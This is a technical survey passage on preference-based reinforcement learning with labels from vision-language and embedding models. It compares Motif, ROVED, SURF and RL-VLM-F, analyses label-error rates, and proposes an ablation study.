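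Another ablation shows more clearly that AI labels did not remove the need for exploration. Motif divides the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times it has appeared in the current game, so the second appearance gives an eighth of the original reward. Without this rule, the agent got stuck in endless loops, seeking weapons and armour it could not use with its available actions. The result does not show whether PEBBLE's novelty reward would also help, because PEBBLE applies that reward before any labels arrive, while Motif's rule discourages repetition during training.

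### Mixing model labels with a judge's labels

In *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025), a model labels most pairs and a person labels some of the uncertain ones. The paper reports that this method matched existing ones on five robot-arm tasks with as few as half the human labels. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach, now called ROVED, to eight Meta-world tasks.

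ROVED gets most of its labels from an embedding model, which converts images and text into lists of numbers that are similar when the image matches the text. Each label takes under 0.009 seconds, compared with about five seconds with Gemini 1.5 Pro. At those speeds, 20,000 labels would take under three minutes instead of about 28 hours.

ROVED adds these labels to PEBBLE and begins with 5,000 steps of exploration before any feedback. The judge first labels 250 pairs, and the procedure below then repeats every 3,000 training steps.

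1. The system draws 128 pairs of 50-step clips. The embedding model scores every frame against the written goal, and the clip with the higher total gets the label.
2. The system checks each label against the reward model's prediction. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to the labelled winner, the measure of disagreement is −log p.
3. It keeps labels with low disagreement and reverses those with very high disagreement.
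4. It sends up to 32 of the remaining pairs to the judge, whose answers train both the reward model and two small networks added to the embedding model.

Step 3 reintroduces a form of pseudo-labelling, because it replaces the embedding model's choice with the reward model's own confident prediction. The system reverses a label when −log p exceeds 3 log 10, where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the clip the embedding model chose. At that point p is below 0.001 and the other clip's probability is above 0.999, a threshold that SURF also uses on some tasks.

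ROVED matched PEBBLE with about half as many judge labels on most tasks. The savings were 63.5% for pressing a button, 66.6% for sweeping a cube and 80% for opening a drawer. Starting from an embedding model adapted to a related task saved more. In the best case, ROVED needed 2,500 labels where PEBBLE needed 25,000, not counting the labels used on the related task. The researchers tried PEBBLE with up to 30,000 labels per task, so the judge was almost certainly a scripted teacher. Savings in human labels could differ.

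With the same number of judge labels, SURF did better than PEBBLE but worse than ROVED on every task. This is the most direct evidence that labels from an outside model can help more than pseudo-labels. However, ROVED also filters its labels and keeps adapting the embedding model, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole difference. The comparison also does not include a version of ROVED with SURF's cropping.

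Ghosh and colleagues also used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, with single images as in RL-VLM-F. On the tasks they tested, ROVED did at least as well with 10,000 Gemini labels as RL-VLM-F did with 20,000. Saving labels can be worthwhile even when a model supplies them, because 10,000 labels at five seconds each take about 14 hours.

However, neither of the two embedding models in the study achieved meaningful success when used as a reward without the judge. When the researchers stopped adapting the embedding model to the judge's answers, ROVED's success rate rose at first and then fell.

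In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) instead trained a specialised labeller. Their preference model learned from robot data that needed no human labels, and they report that it gave accurate preferences on new tasks and instructions.

### Missing motion and near-identical images

A single image does not show how the agent moved, so a robot arm that pushed a drawer open smoothly can look the same as one that hit it repeatedly. *VARP* (2025) draws the agent's path on the final image, which improved label accuracy by about 15–20% on Meta-world tasks. Showing the VLM a whole clip would be simpler, but *VLM-AR3L* (2026) still compares single images because VLMs are less reliable with several images or video.

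In their study of labelling errors, which also covered SURF, Li and colleagues measured how often three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL gave the wrong label. They then compared agents trained on these labels with agents trained on labels with the same error rate but random errors. Higher returns are better, and the two tasks use different scales.

| Task and model | Wrong labels | Return with VLM labels | Return with random errors |
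|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| Cart and pole, 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| Cart and pole, 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Football, 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Football, 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Football, 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The first row is surprising because the agent learned to balance the pole from labels that were barely better than chance. Most of the errors were on pairs of similar images, such as two poles leaning at nearly the same angle in opposite directions. A wrong label on such a pair does little damage. Training raises one image's reward and lowers the other's, and these changes nearly cancel out if the reward model treats the images almost identically. Random errors do more damage because they also affect pairs in which one pole is upright and the other has fallen, where the changes do not cancel.

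The other rows do not show a consistent advantage for the VLM's pattern of errors, and the larger models have only one run each. No agent solved the football task. In one example, the VLM reported that the ball was out of view when it was already in the goal. RL-VLM-F did much better on this task, but it used a different VLM, hid the robot and started the gripper near the ball.

Errors on near-identical pairs should harm SURF less than random errors, because such pairs should rarely pass its confidence threshold. But the pairs that pass are mostly ones a VLM already labels well, so pseudo-labels might add little to cheap VLM labels. Training SURF on the VLM's labels would have tested both predictions, but Li and colleagues did not do this.

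### The missing ablation

The table shows which of the four techniques the three main systems use.

| System | Exploration before feedback | Relabelling | Pseudo-labels | Cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F | Not in the published algorithm | Yes | No | No |
| Motif | Replaced by recorded games | No, the reward is fixed | No | No |
| ROVED | Yes | Yes, as part of PEBBLE | Partly, through reversed labels | No |

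No ablation of these systems removes one of the four techniques while a model supplies the labels. RL-VLM-F's tests vary the prompt and the VLM, while ROVED's vary how queries are chosen and how the embedding model is trained. The fact that a system keeps a technique is weak evidence that the technique helps, because researchers who build on PEBBLE's code get exploration and relabelling by default.

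*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) gives a reason for keeping exploration before VLM feedback. Its warm-up stage uses an entropy reward so that training does not start from a nearly empty replay buffer, a problem that remains however easy labels are to obtain. The paper also warns that an agent may behave undesirably while it explores without feedback, which matters less in simulation than on a physical robot. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) avoids relabelling by training the policy directly on the VLM's preferences, so no learned rewards can go out of date.

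A proper test would compare an agent trained with all four techniques against four versions that each leave one out. It would use short clips instead of single images so that cropping is possible. All five versions would be trained twice, once with 400 correct scripted labels to represent a small human budget and once with 20,000 VLM labels to represent cheap AI feedback. If removing pseudo-labels lowered the agent's performance only with the scripted labels, that would suggest AI labels make pseudo-labels unnecessary. Relabelling would still be useful alongside AI labels if removing it lowered performance in both cases.

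Two further conditions would help explain the results. One would use 20,000 correct scripted labels to test whether a technique becomes unnecessary simply because labels are plentiful. The other would use 20,000 scripted labels with random errors at the VLM's error rate to test whether the VLM's particular mistakes matter.

The VLM labels would take the most time. Running five versions on three tasks, five times each, would require 1.5 million labels. At five seconds per query, labeling one pair at a time would take 87 days. Parallel queries would shorten this considerably, and a faster judge such as ROVED's embedding model could label the same number of pairs in under four hours.
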